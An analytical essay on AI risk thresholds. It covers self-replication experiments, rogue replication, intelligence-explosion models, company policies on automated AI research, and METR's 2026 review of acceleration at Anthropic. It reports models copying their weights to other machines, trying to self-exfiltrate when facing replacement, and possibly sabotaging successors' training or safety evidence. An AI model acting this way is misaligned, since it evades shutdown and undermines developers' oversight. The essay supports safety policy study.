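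Smaller models that anyone can download also replicated themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which ran on a single high-end chip, did so in 33% of the runs it did not refuse. The larger Qwen3.5-122B did so in 19%, though it gained full control of the target computer in 64%. As in AISI's tests, installing a working copy was harder than the earlier steps. Claude Opus 4.6 had largely overcome that difficulty, at least under easy conditions.

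In some trials the new copy went on to attack another machine. After a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a computer in Canada to one in the United States, then to one in Finland and one in India. This took 2 hours 41 minutes without human help, and Air and colleagues then stopped the experiment.

The researchers had made the targets easy. Each had one simple weakness, no defences and a chip powerful enough to run the model. Most computers on the internet lack such a chip. The Claude and GPT models also copied Qwen's weights rather than their own, which their developers keep on company servers. To replicate itself, one of those models would first have to copy its own weights off those servers. An open model does not face that obstacle, and its developer cannot recall it after release.

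The experiment is strong evidence that current models can carry out the technical core of replication, but weak evidence about whether the copies would last long outside a laboratory. Air and colleagues did not test whether copies could earn money or hide from people looking for them. They also did not test whether an AI would try to replicate without being instructed to, but they cited earlier work in which more than half of the models tested attempted to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and had access to a group of servers. In another experiment, models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that their developers planned to replace them.

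By the time these results came out, replication had lost most of its formal role. Air and colleagues noted that Anthropic's 2026 policy had dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of abilities that might lead to loss of control. They rated the evidence on autonomous replication "Speculative" because the only two studies they had on it conflicted. Their review covers models up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the improvement that Air and colleagues found. They also warn that fully realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly, a problem that newer models will not solve. For replication, such a test would mean releasing an AI onto the internet and seeing whether people could stop it.

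### What would make replication catastrophic

In 2024 METR described rogue replication as a separate threat, in which AI agents gain resources and evade attempts to shut them down. This is a harder test than the one Barnes described a year earlier, because it again requires AI agents to overcome human resistance. In its November 2025 evaluation, METR counted rogue replication as one of two likely precursors to an AI takeover, along with AI that greatly speeds up AI research.

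METR doubted that models would soon be able to replicate autonomously, because a rogue AI would face active opponents such as the police and banks' fraud teams. Evading them would require carrying out complex operations very reliably, and models that solved hour-long programming problems still made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a party. Even when METR extended the trend in its software tests using pessimistic assumptions, it expected models to fall short through the spring of 2026. METR warned that a breakthrough could overturn this forecast sooner, and the period it covered has now ended.

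A simple calculation shows how much depends on human resistance. Suppose that 100 copies of an AI are running. Each month they set up new copies equal to a fraction *b* of their number, while people shut down a fraction *d*. After *t* months, the number of copies is

100 × (1 + *b* − *d*)^*t*

If *b* is 20% a month and nobody resists, 100 copies become about 7,900 after two years. If people shut down 20% of the copies each month, there are still 100. If they shut down 30%, about eight are left. As with the neutrons in Fermi's reactor, whether the copies multiply or die out depends on a threshold, but this threshold depends on the defenders as well as the AI.

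RepliBench and the Palisade experiment both provide evidence about *b*, but neither measures *d*. Barnes's proviso set *d* to zero. That was sensible for an early warning, since nobody knew how well people would respond, but it means an AI could pass the test and still die out in practice.

Both numbers would change over time. The copies would share the same weights and perhaps behave in similar ways, so a method that detected one might detect nearly all of them. But copies that survived the first attempts to remove them might learn to hide better, and companies might hesitate to shut down thousands of machines that their customers were using. To remove the AI permanently, people would have to find every copy, because any that remained could start replicating again.

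Even a population of AIs that nobody could eliminate would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. Computer viruses have survived for decades without threatening civilisation. Some people who think it would be very hard to shut down every rogue AI accept that the ability to replicate would not be enough for a takeover. A takeover would probably also require much greater abilities or resources, or an existing role in something like the armed forces. Replication would be a point of no return only if the copies could survive attempts to remove them and also do enormous harm, either immediately or after becoming more capable.

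The last possibility is the hardest to rule out. A population of copies that never improved would soon compete for work with newer and cheaper AI systems, and face defenders using those systems. To keep up, the copies would have to improve themselves or train better successors, and an AI that could do that would be dangerous even if it never left its developer's servers.

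## Automated AI research as the threshold, from 2024

An AI that could train a better successor would not need to escape from its developer, because the developer would supply the computers and ask it to continue the work. In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for AI systems that could take over AI research and development (R&D) or greatly speed it up. The same update reduced replication to a checkpoint. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for automated AI R&D.

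### The case for this threshold

Tests for help with biological weapons or hacking each cover only one kind of harm. Automated research could bring both abilities, along with others that nobody has thought to test for. In 2024, Anthropic said it worried that AI might advance too quickly and unpredictably for the company to evaluate and deal with new risks. It also thought that automating AI research might be an early sign that AI could soon automate research in other fields.

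Much of the case for this threshold is that AI progress could outpace efforts to manage its risks. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If AI progress doubled in speed, six months would bring as much progress as a year does today, and a report could be badly out of date before the next one appeared. Designing a new test, securing a data centre and passing a law would still take about as long as they do now, unless AI sped them up too.

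Some existing safeguards might also stop working. Many proposals for regulating AI would track computer chips or require safety tests for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) point out that such rules would miss a great deal if AI became far more capable on the same chips. Regulators would have to monitor what companies did internally, including with unreleased models.

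The other part of the case is that each generation of AI could shape the next. An AI that does research may write the training code, choose the data and run the safety tests. If it has bad goals, it could pass them on to its successor and adjust the tests to hide them. A mistake might also survive from one generation to the next if every system that checks the work makes it too.

People could insist on approving each step, but Conitzer doubts this would be enough. A judge may already be reluctant to overrule an opaque AI system that has labelled a defendant "high-risk", and a researcher would find it even harder to argue with a superhuman AI about a still more capable one. Some people hope that AI could also do the safety research, so that safety keeps up with the rest of AI research. Conitzer answers that the system that takes over safety research will be the last one people have made safe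 themselves. He thinks this approach would be better than nothing, but a "Hail Mary".

Faster research would not necessarily hurt anyone directly. Conitzer describes three results that people have in mind when they imagine the process taking off. AI might become much better at things like hacking and proving theorems but stay mostly within computers. It might run factories and robots in ways people could still follow. Or it might understand the world in ways people could not follow, so that asking people for their opinion would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

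Anthropic's post *When AI Builds Itself*, which Conitzer quotes, predicts fairly mild effects for most people, because AI cannot speed up elections or quickly show what a drug does over decades of use. This is a good argument about everyday life, but it is less reassuring about cyberattacks, which do not depend on such slow processes.

### The research feedback model

Good's argument left out how much each generation would improve on the last. Eth and Davidson tried to estimate this from data. They assumed that AI could do all the work of AI research and that the supply of chips stayed the same, so any further progress had to come from software. By software they mean everything except the chips, including a model's design, training methods, data and surrounding tools. They call runaway progress from software alone a software intelligence explosion.

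In the simplest example, a company has enough chips to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the company can run its AI with half as much computing power, so the same chips now support two researchers. The next doubling in efficiency is harder, since the easiest ideas are gone.

Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling needs six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the third needs 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. The work triples while the workforce only doubles, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If each doubling instead takes one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the second takes one and a half months and the third just over one month. In the model, efficiency then becomes infinite eight months after the start.

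The general version has one important number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when total research effort doubles. If *R* is all the research effort so far and *S* is the amount of useful thinking that a fixed set of chips can do, then

*S* is proportional to *R*^*r*

Each doubling of *S* therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much total research as the one before. It also starts with twice as many AI researchers, or the same number working twice as productively, so it takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2 times as long. This ratio is less than 1 when *r* is greater than 1, so progress speeds up if doubling the total research more than doubles the quality of the software.

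This is a special case of the growth equation for seed AI, with the exponent *a* equal to 2 − 1/*r*. The table shows how long successive doublings would take if the first one took a month.

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 days | 41 days | 55 days | 74 days | 100 days |
| 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 1.4 | 30 days | 25 days | 20 days | 17 days | 14 days |
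| 3 | 30 days | 19 days | 12 days | 8 days | 5 days |

Even the top row might be dangerous. Five doublings in 300 days would make the software about 30 times as good. Eth and Davidson think the best AI systems may now improve by a similar amount each year, counting better chips and higher spending, but this improvement would happen when AI could already do all of its developers' research. Nobody knows how far the growth in the lower rows could go before physical limits stopped it.

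### What the estimates say

The computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to one estimate with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The cost of running a model of a given quality fell faster, halving about every 3.6 months from late 2021, partly because hardware got cheaper and profit margins shrank. Eth and Davidson settled on a rough halving time of six months for both. They guessed that full automation would shorten this to a month or two at first.

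The reason to expect such a jump is the size of the new workforce. The computers that train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Eth and Davidson expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. However, the first AI that can match a top researcher might need thousands of seconds to do what the researcher does in one. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people, and the jump would come later, as the system got cheaper to run.

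To estimate *r*, they relied mostly on studies by Epoch AI, which compared improvements in software with growth in the number of researchers:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (how much data a system needs) | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles of a standard type | 3.5 |

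Four of the five estimates are above 1. Eth and Davidson gave most weight to image recognition, which they considered closest to the AI that might automate research, and an early analysis by Epoch AI suggested that *r* for language models was at least as high. But the range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both a slowdown and an explosion. That estimate also measures how efficiently developers can train a system, whereas the feedback in the example comes from running more copies. Eth and Davidson's partial answer was that the estimates leave out new abilities. These have mattered more than efficiency, so the true value of *r* might be higher.

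*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts to a lack of strong evidence, and argues that the existing studies used flawed data and models. One problem is that the computing power available to each researcher grew along with the number of researchers. If some of the progress came from the extra computing power, a study that credits it all to the extra researchers will overestimate *r*.

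### Would a shortage of computing power stop it?

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, and every test takes up chips. A company that could run 100 experiments a day before it automated its research could still run only 100 a day afterwards. The AI might choose better experiments and make fewer mistakes, but much of the new AI workforce could be idle until chips became available.

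This could easily change the result. Suppose that *r* is 1.4, so each doubling in software needs 1.64 times as much research as the last. If twice as many AI researchers did twice as much research, each doubling would take 18% less time. If they did only 50% more, because they had to share the same chips, each doubling would take 9% longer and there would be no explosion.

Eth and Davidson accept that the shortage would slow progress, but they think researchers could find ways around it. Better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments in the past. If each doubling in software also halved the computing power that an experiment needed, the number of experiments would grow as fast as the number of AI researchers, and the original condition for an explosion would apply again. They respond similarly to the objection that training a new generation of models takes months,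 arguing that more efficient training could also be quicker.

How well this works depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If an idea that helps a small AI model usually helps a large one, researchers can test more and more ideas with a fixed supply of chips. But if many ideas fail only at full size, researchers still need large experiments to test them. The model does not establish which is the case.

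Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* presents a fuller model that treats research effort and computing power for experiments separately, holds the computing power fixed, and allows for limits on how good software can get. In a summary of the results, Davidson guessed that there was about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

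The model makes it reasonable to take an explosion seriously, but it does not show that automating research would start one. It also describes what happens after AI can do all of the research. Until then, people still limit the pace. If AI did 80% of a project instantly and people took as long as before to do the other 20%, the project would finish at most five times as fast. AI might therefore do more and more of a company's research for years before progress changed dramatically, which makes it hard to decide where to set a threshold.

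### How Anthropic's definition changed

Conitzer ran into the same difficulty in October 2026, when he joined a working group on the conditions under which it would make sense to start recursive self-improvement. The members soon realised that they had to agree on a definition. They wondered, for example, whether it counted if people still did some of the steps, or if AI did everything but people had to supply the chips and approve its proposals. Anthropic has revised its answer to this sort of question several times, and says in its latest policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

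In the October 2024 version, a model could reach the threshold in either of two ways. One was to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who worked remotely. The other was to cause a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, which Anthropic measured by the effective compute of the world's most capable model. It estimated that three things had increased effective compute each year from 2018 to 2024:

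- Developers used 4.2 times as much computing power to train leading models.
- Better algorithms had the same effect as another 2.8-fold increase.
- Improvements made after the main training, such as better tools and instructions, were worth another factor of 3.

Multiplying these gives about 35. Two years of growth at that rate is 35 × 35, or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. If effective compute grew about 1,000-fold in a single year, or if Anthropic projected that it would, the model would have crossed the threshold.

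The calculation is less precise than it looks. Anthropic called the factor of 3 an informal estimate, and squaring the total magnifies any error in it. The threshold would be about 550 with a factor of 2 and about 2,200 with a factor of 4. The test also included growth from any cause, so a surge in spending on chips would have counted towards the threshold even if AI had done none of the research.

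An AI might replace a junior researcher long before it could double the pace of the whole field, and in March 2025 Anthropic assigned these abilities to separate levels. A model that could replace a junior researcher would reach AI R&D-4. Anthropic would then have to protect it against theft by non-state attackers and explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing bad goals. A model that could cause the dramatic acceleration would reach AI R&D-5, which also required protection against states. The definition of dramatic acceleration, including the figure of 1,000, stayed the same.

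By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached AI R&D-4, and said that ruling this out required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of the policy that dropped the level for replacing a junior researcher.

The new threshold covered AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security. Anthropic gave energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself as examples, but decided to test only for AI research at first, partly because it was easier to assess. A model would cross the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic had kept the old comparison but dropped the calculation behind it.

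Readers could take that to mean either that AI's abilities improved twice as fast or that each researcher got twice as much done. These are different, because doubling research effort does not necessarily double the rate of progress. In April 2026 Anthropic explained that it meant AI's abilities. In its example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so doubling the rate of progress would mean growth of about 81-fold in a year, as much as in two normal years.

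The April version also changed the test. A model could now cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It could also cross if the rate of progress doubled compared with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing much to the research, instead of the rate from 2018 to 2024. For this second route, it had to be plausible that progress could accelerate further if the trend continued, and that automation was responsible for much of the doubling, so a doubling due only to more chips or staff would no longer count.

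Anthropic changed the threshold again in July 2026. Progress now has to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models before AI was contributing much. Further acceleration also has to be likely, whereas in April it only had to be possible.

Suppose an index of AI ability rose by 10 points a year during its best period before AI helped with research. The easy improvements have since run out, and people working without AI would now manage only 4 points a year. With AI's help, the index rises by 9. That is more than twice 4, so it would satisfy the comparison in the April version, but the July version would require a rise of at least 20 points a year.

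Anthropic explained that it wanted the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If AI only offsets a slowdown that would otherwise have happened, progress may well continue at the same rate rather than accelerate. This reasoning makes sense if the worry is an explosion. But in the example AI is responsible for more than half of all progress, so people may already depend on it heavily and have trouble checking its work. A test based on the speed of progress would not detect this.

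A stricter definition also means that the commitments tied to it take effect later. Anthropic must have outside experts review a risk report if the report covers a model past this threshold and the public version omits a great deal. Anthropic has also promised to delay development if it has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. If all competitors with similar models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it can match those measures.

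### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to what those researchers could do in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can act as a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

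The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework separates acceleration from automation. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use makes AI progress substantially faster than it has been historically. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly the same cost.

| Company | Threshold | What it takes to reach it | Main job |
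|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Automated R&D | Replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or double the rate of progress | Policy trigger |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High | Help as much as a mid-career engineer for every researcher | Policy trigger, and early warning of Critical |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical | Act as a superhuman research scientist, or make progress five times as fast for several months | Policy trigger |
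| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Acceleration | Make AI progress substantially faster | Policy trigger |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Automation | Replace any team working on AI, at a similar cost | Policy trigger |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could reach different conclusions about the same model. A model that tripled the pace of AI progress could pass Anthropic's test of acceleration while falling well short of OpenAI's test for Critical. A system that replaced one Google research team might be unable to replace Anthropic's whole research staff. Anthropic's test is easier to pass on cost, though, because it counts a system that costs several times as much as the people it replaces.

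The tests also differ in timing. A company can check whether a model can do a researcher's job before relying on it for research. Nobody can confirm that progress has been five times as fast for several months until those months are over, and by then the company may have trained several new generations of models. Anthropic allows for this by counting expected as well as observed acceleration, although that means trusting a forecast.

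The consequences of crossing a trigger differ by company. OpenAI's framework requires strong security for a model at High, and a halt to development at Critical until the company has worked out what safeguards would be enough. Google DeepMind's framework extends its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its research levels. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy, as GovAI describes them, required the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

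For models that cross the threshold, Anthropic now plans to keep records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for signs of trouble from outsiders, its own staff or the AI systems themselves. It also plans ambitious research on security. Its recommendations for the whole industry go much further, but it will not promise to follow them alone. They would require a developer to show that nobody could use the model to cause a catastrophe, including the developer's own chief executive or a team backed by a powerful state.

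Anthropic's old checkpoint for software tasks was the clearest early warning in any of these policies. It was meant to come well before automated research, so a model below the checkpoint would also be below the threshold for automated research.

### Danger from reliance and access

The February 2026 policy also introduced a threshold called "high-stakes sabotage opportunities". Anthropic had moved towards this idea in May 2025, when it said that the danger from a model at AI R&D-4 generally came from the model sabotaging the company's work, and did not depend on somebody stealing the model.

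To reach the new threshold, an AI system must be heavily relied on, have extensive access to sensitive assets, and have a moderate ability to pursue goals by itself and deceive people. Together, these must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the chance of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expected systems used heavily inside AI companies to reach the threshold first, because they could interfere with their successors' training and with the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

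Suppose a company gives one model two jobs. The first is helping customers plan holidays. The second is writing the code for training the next model and checking the results of safety tests. The model's abilities are the same in both jobs, but only the second gives it a chance to plant a hidden goal in its successor and conceal the evidence. A company could therefore cross the threshold just by giving an existing model more permissions. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between what an AI can do and what people let it do, though Anthropic draws a more worrying conclusion from it.

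Under this threshold, catastrophic danger can also begin before anyone is harmed. If an AI corrupted its successor's training, nobody would be hurt that day, and the company might go on working normally for years, but the sabotage could become irreversible if nobody found it in time. Anthropic notes that irreversible sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed, since people could usually undo damage they knew about.

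At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first, developers can argue that the systems are not capable enough. As that becomes less convincing, they would need other evidence, such as limits on what each system can access, human review of its code, monitoring, and tests of whether it tends to deceive people. Anthropic warns that once AI does much of the research behind that evidence, developers must consider whether the AI has manipulated that evidence.

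By July 2026 Anthropic had renamed the threshold "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" but kept the same definition. A misaligned system has goals its developers did not intend. The new name puts more emphasis on the system's goals, but an AI can still reach the threshold without having bad ones, because the threshold depends on whether it could do the damage if something or somebody directed it to.

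This threshold avoids a weakness in the tests for automated research, because an AI could corrupt an important piece of work before it can double the pace of progress or replace a whole research staff. However, it is much vaguer, since the policy gives no figures for heavy reliance, extensive access or moderate skill at deception. Two companies could give similar systems similar access and disagree about whether they had crossed the threshold, and a company in a hurry would have an incentive to decide that it had not. Still, a company directly controls how much it relies on an AI system and what the system can access. It can remove the system's permissions in an afternoon, provided that it can still do the work without them.

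## Whether the automated-research threshold was reached in 2026

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic as basing the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had said in its safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the assessment is about a single model and the prospectus is about where Anthropic's research is heading.

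Anthropic's policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, so the company had reached the threshold by its own standard. It is less clear whether progress had actually doubled in speed by then. Most of the evidence comes from METR, which saw far more than it could publish.

### The February report

In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support it.

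Part of the evidence was an internal Anthropic survey about how staff used the model. METR thought it revealed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of the other evidence was not public, including Anthropic's own tests of research ability and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

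METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up a research team's work while still being far from able to replace the team.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. Anthropic was therefore right about the danger from Opus 4.6, but it had not shown that it would notice when a later model was more dangerous. METR recommended that Anthropic report evidence that would give earlier signs of progress.

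### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR got a much closer look later that year, when its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

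METR published the results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main public evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared the score's rate of increase since October 2025 with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

| METR's estimate | Current pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
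|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A figure of 1.9 means Anthropic's models improved about as much in one year as they previously would have in nearly two. The confidence interval is good evidence that progress sped up, but it extends well above and below 2, so it is unclear from the index whether the rate of progress doubled.

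METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

The apparent pace of progress also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He argues that this reading fails if we include models that Anthropic has used internally but not released. Outsiders would normally have no way to check this claim.

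Benchmarks measure only some of what matters. METR's estimate covers "well-specified" tasks, which a computer or another language model can grade. METR acknowledged that progress on messier tasks might not have accelerated as much (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). Anthropic's models were also approaching the maximum scores on many of its benchmarks, which makes further improvement harder to measure.

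### How much of the acceleration came from AI

Progress can speed up for reasons other than automated research. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but said this was very uncertain. Other factors had probably contributed to the first part, in late 2025.

If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 2, and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. By this rough calculation, AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project also put the acceleration due to AI at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

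AI was not yet doing the research alone. METR found that AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon be able to.

The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR had to leave out its estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measurements and details of what might slow future research. Cotra adds that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration were redacted too.

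The assessment had other limits. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague with no such conflict review that person's work. METR also disclosed that it might lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

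These are reasons for caution, but they don't all suggest a smaller acceleration. METR thought the redacted evidence made the case stronger than the public evidence alone did, and it had no obvious reason to exaggerate. But METR also said that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have ended the argument.

### Cotra's calculation

The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who wrote the Bio Anchors report, now works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She also argued that AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two, and perhaps by a factor of ten.

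She began with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by improvements in software. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all the extra progress. Let *A* be the overall speed-up and *s* the share of normal progress that came from software. Software must then improve

1 + (*A* − 1) / *s*

times as fast as before. If software used to supply half of all progress, doubling the total means that software must improve three times as fast. If it used to supply two thirds, the answer is 2.5. Anthropic's estimates for 2018 to 2024 put *s* at about 0.6 and the answer at 2.7. Cotra's own estimate was 2.5 to 3, which she widened to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it were uncertain.

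The next step concerns the researchers' labour, which does not drive software progress alone, since experiments also need computing power. Cotra used a standard economic formula, called a Cobb-Douglas function, and assumed that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

rate of software progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments follows its previous trend, labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up. A twofold to threefold speed-up therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

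Finally, Cotra allowed for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI must help more and more to maintain the faster pace. She thought the necessary speed-up might be about tenfold after several months, although she said it could be substantially more or less.

Cotra asks readers to imagine researchers who experience ten days for every day that passes outside, so that they think, read and type ten times as fast but get no extra computing power for their experiments. This differs from giving each researcher ten assistants, since a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person.

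The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table uses *s* = 0.6 and omits the final allowance for harder ideas. The last three columns show how much researchers' labour would have to speed up if it made up two thirds, half or one third of the inputs to software progress, with computing power for experiments making up the rest.

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Software speed-up | Labour counts for two thirds | Half (Cotra's assumption) | One third |
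|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 9.0 | 19 | 81 |

If AI is responsible for a speed-up of 1.7 instead of 2, the labour estimate under Cotra's assumption falls from about seven to less than five. Extra computing power for experiments would also lower the estimate. If Anthropic had twice as much as its old trend implied, researchers would need only half the increase in labour.

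The formula could also be wrong. It assumes that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power. If experiments impose a hard limit, speeding up researchers beyond some point adds nothing, and no speed-up in labour could double the pace. Part of the acceleration would then need another explanation.

Ideas also don't always get harder to find at a steady rate, since a new method can make new easy improvements possible. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks reinforcement learning did this recently, and that some progress therefore came from research getting easier rather than from more effort. If so, the last step of Cotra's calculation adds too much.

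Cotra noted that Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, close to her figure of ten. This is weak support, because METR's review in May had found that staff surveys were a poor basis for Anthropic's conclusions. Her argument supports a speed-up of more than two times much better than it supports the figure of ten, because if AI has doubled overall progress with no help from extra computing power, researchers must be getting more than twice as much done.

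### Evidence for a smaller speed-up

Earlier measures of productivity were mostly lower. In METR (2026), a survey on the use of AI tools, respondents thought the tools made their work twice as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier, and expected only 2.5 times by March 2027. Their median estimate of the gain in speed was higher, at three times, but METR expected it to overstate the gain in value.

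In April, Anthropic appeared to endorse the claim that Mythos had made its employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says one straightforward reading is that Mythos helped as much as if each employee could work four hours in every hour, and calls this very unlikely.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to avoid relying on self-reports by using the amount of code Anthropic's staff produced, which in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times its 2021–2024 level. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what researchers achieved, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some METR colleagues disagreed. The calculation overstates the gain if AI writes longer code than a person would for the same job, which it might easily do.

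These figures don't rule out a tenfold speed-up in October, since they come from earlier in the year and measure somewhat different things. But researchers would have had to speed up very quickly over the summer, which most people who follow the subject had not expected. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz was less surprised by METR's result than by how many people found it surprising, since Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Opus 5.5.

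Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant acceleration in its own progress as of October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

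A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview reported by The News International, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. An interview is weaker evidence about the pace of progress than a measurement, and the measurement showed a steady pace. It also showed that a company can hand most of its coding to AI without its models improving any faster. Kavukcuoglu's claim and the measurement could both be right if AI is doing a lot of useful research while the easy improvements run out, leaving the overall pace about the same. Anthropic rewrote its threshold in July to exclude that situation.

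In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted results that had not been used to fit it. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: Epoch AI's general index, METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete, and an index of mathematical ability. The best explanation was a switch to a steeper straight line when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as earlier ones.

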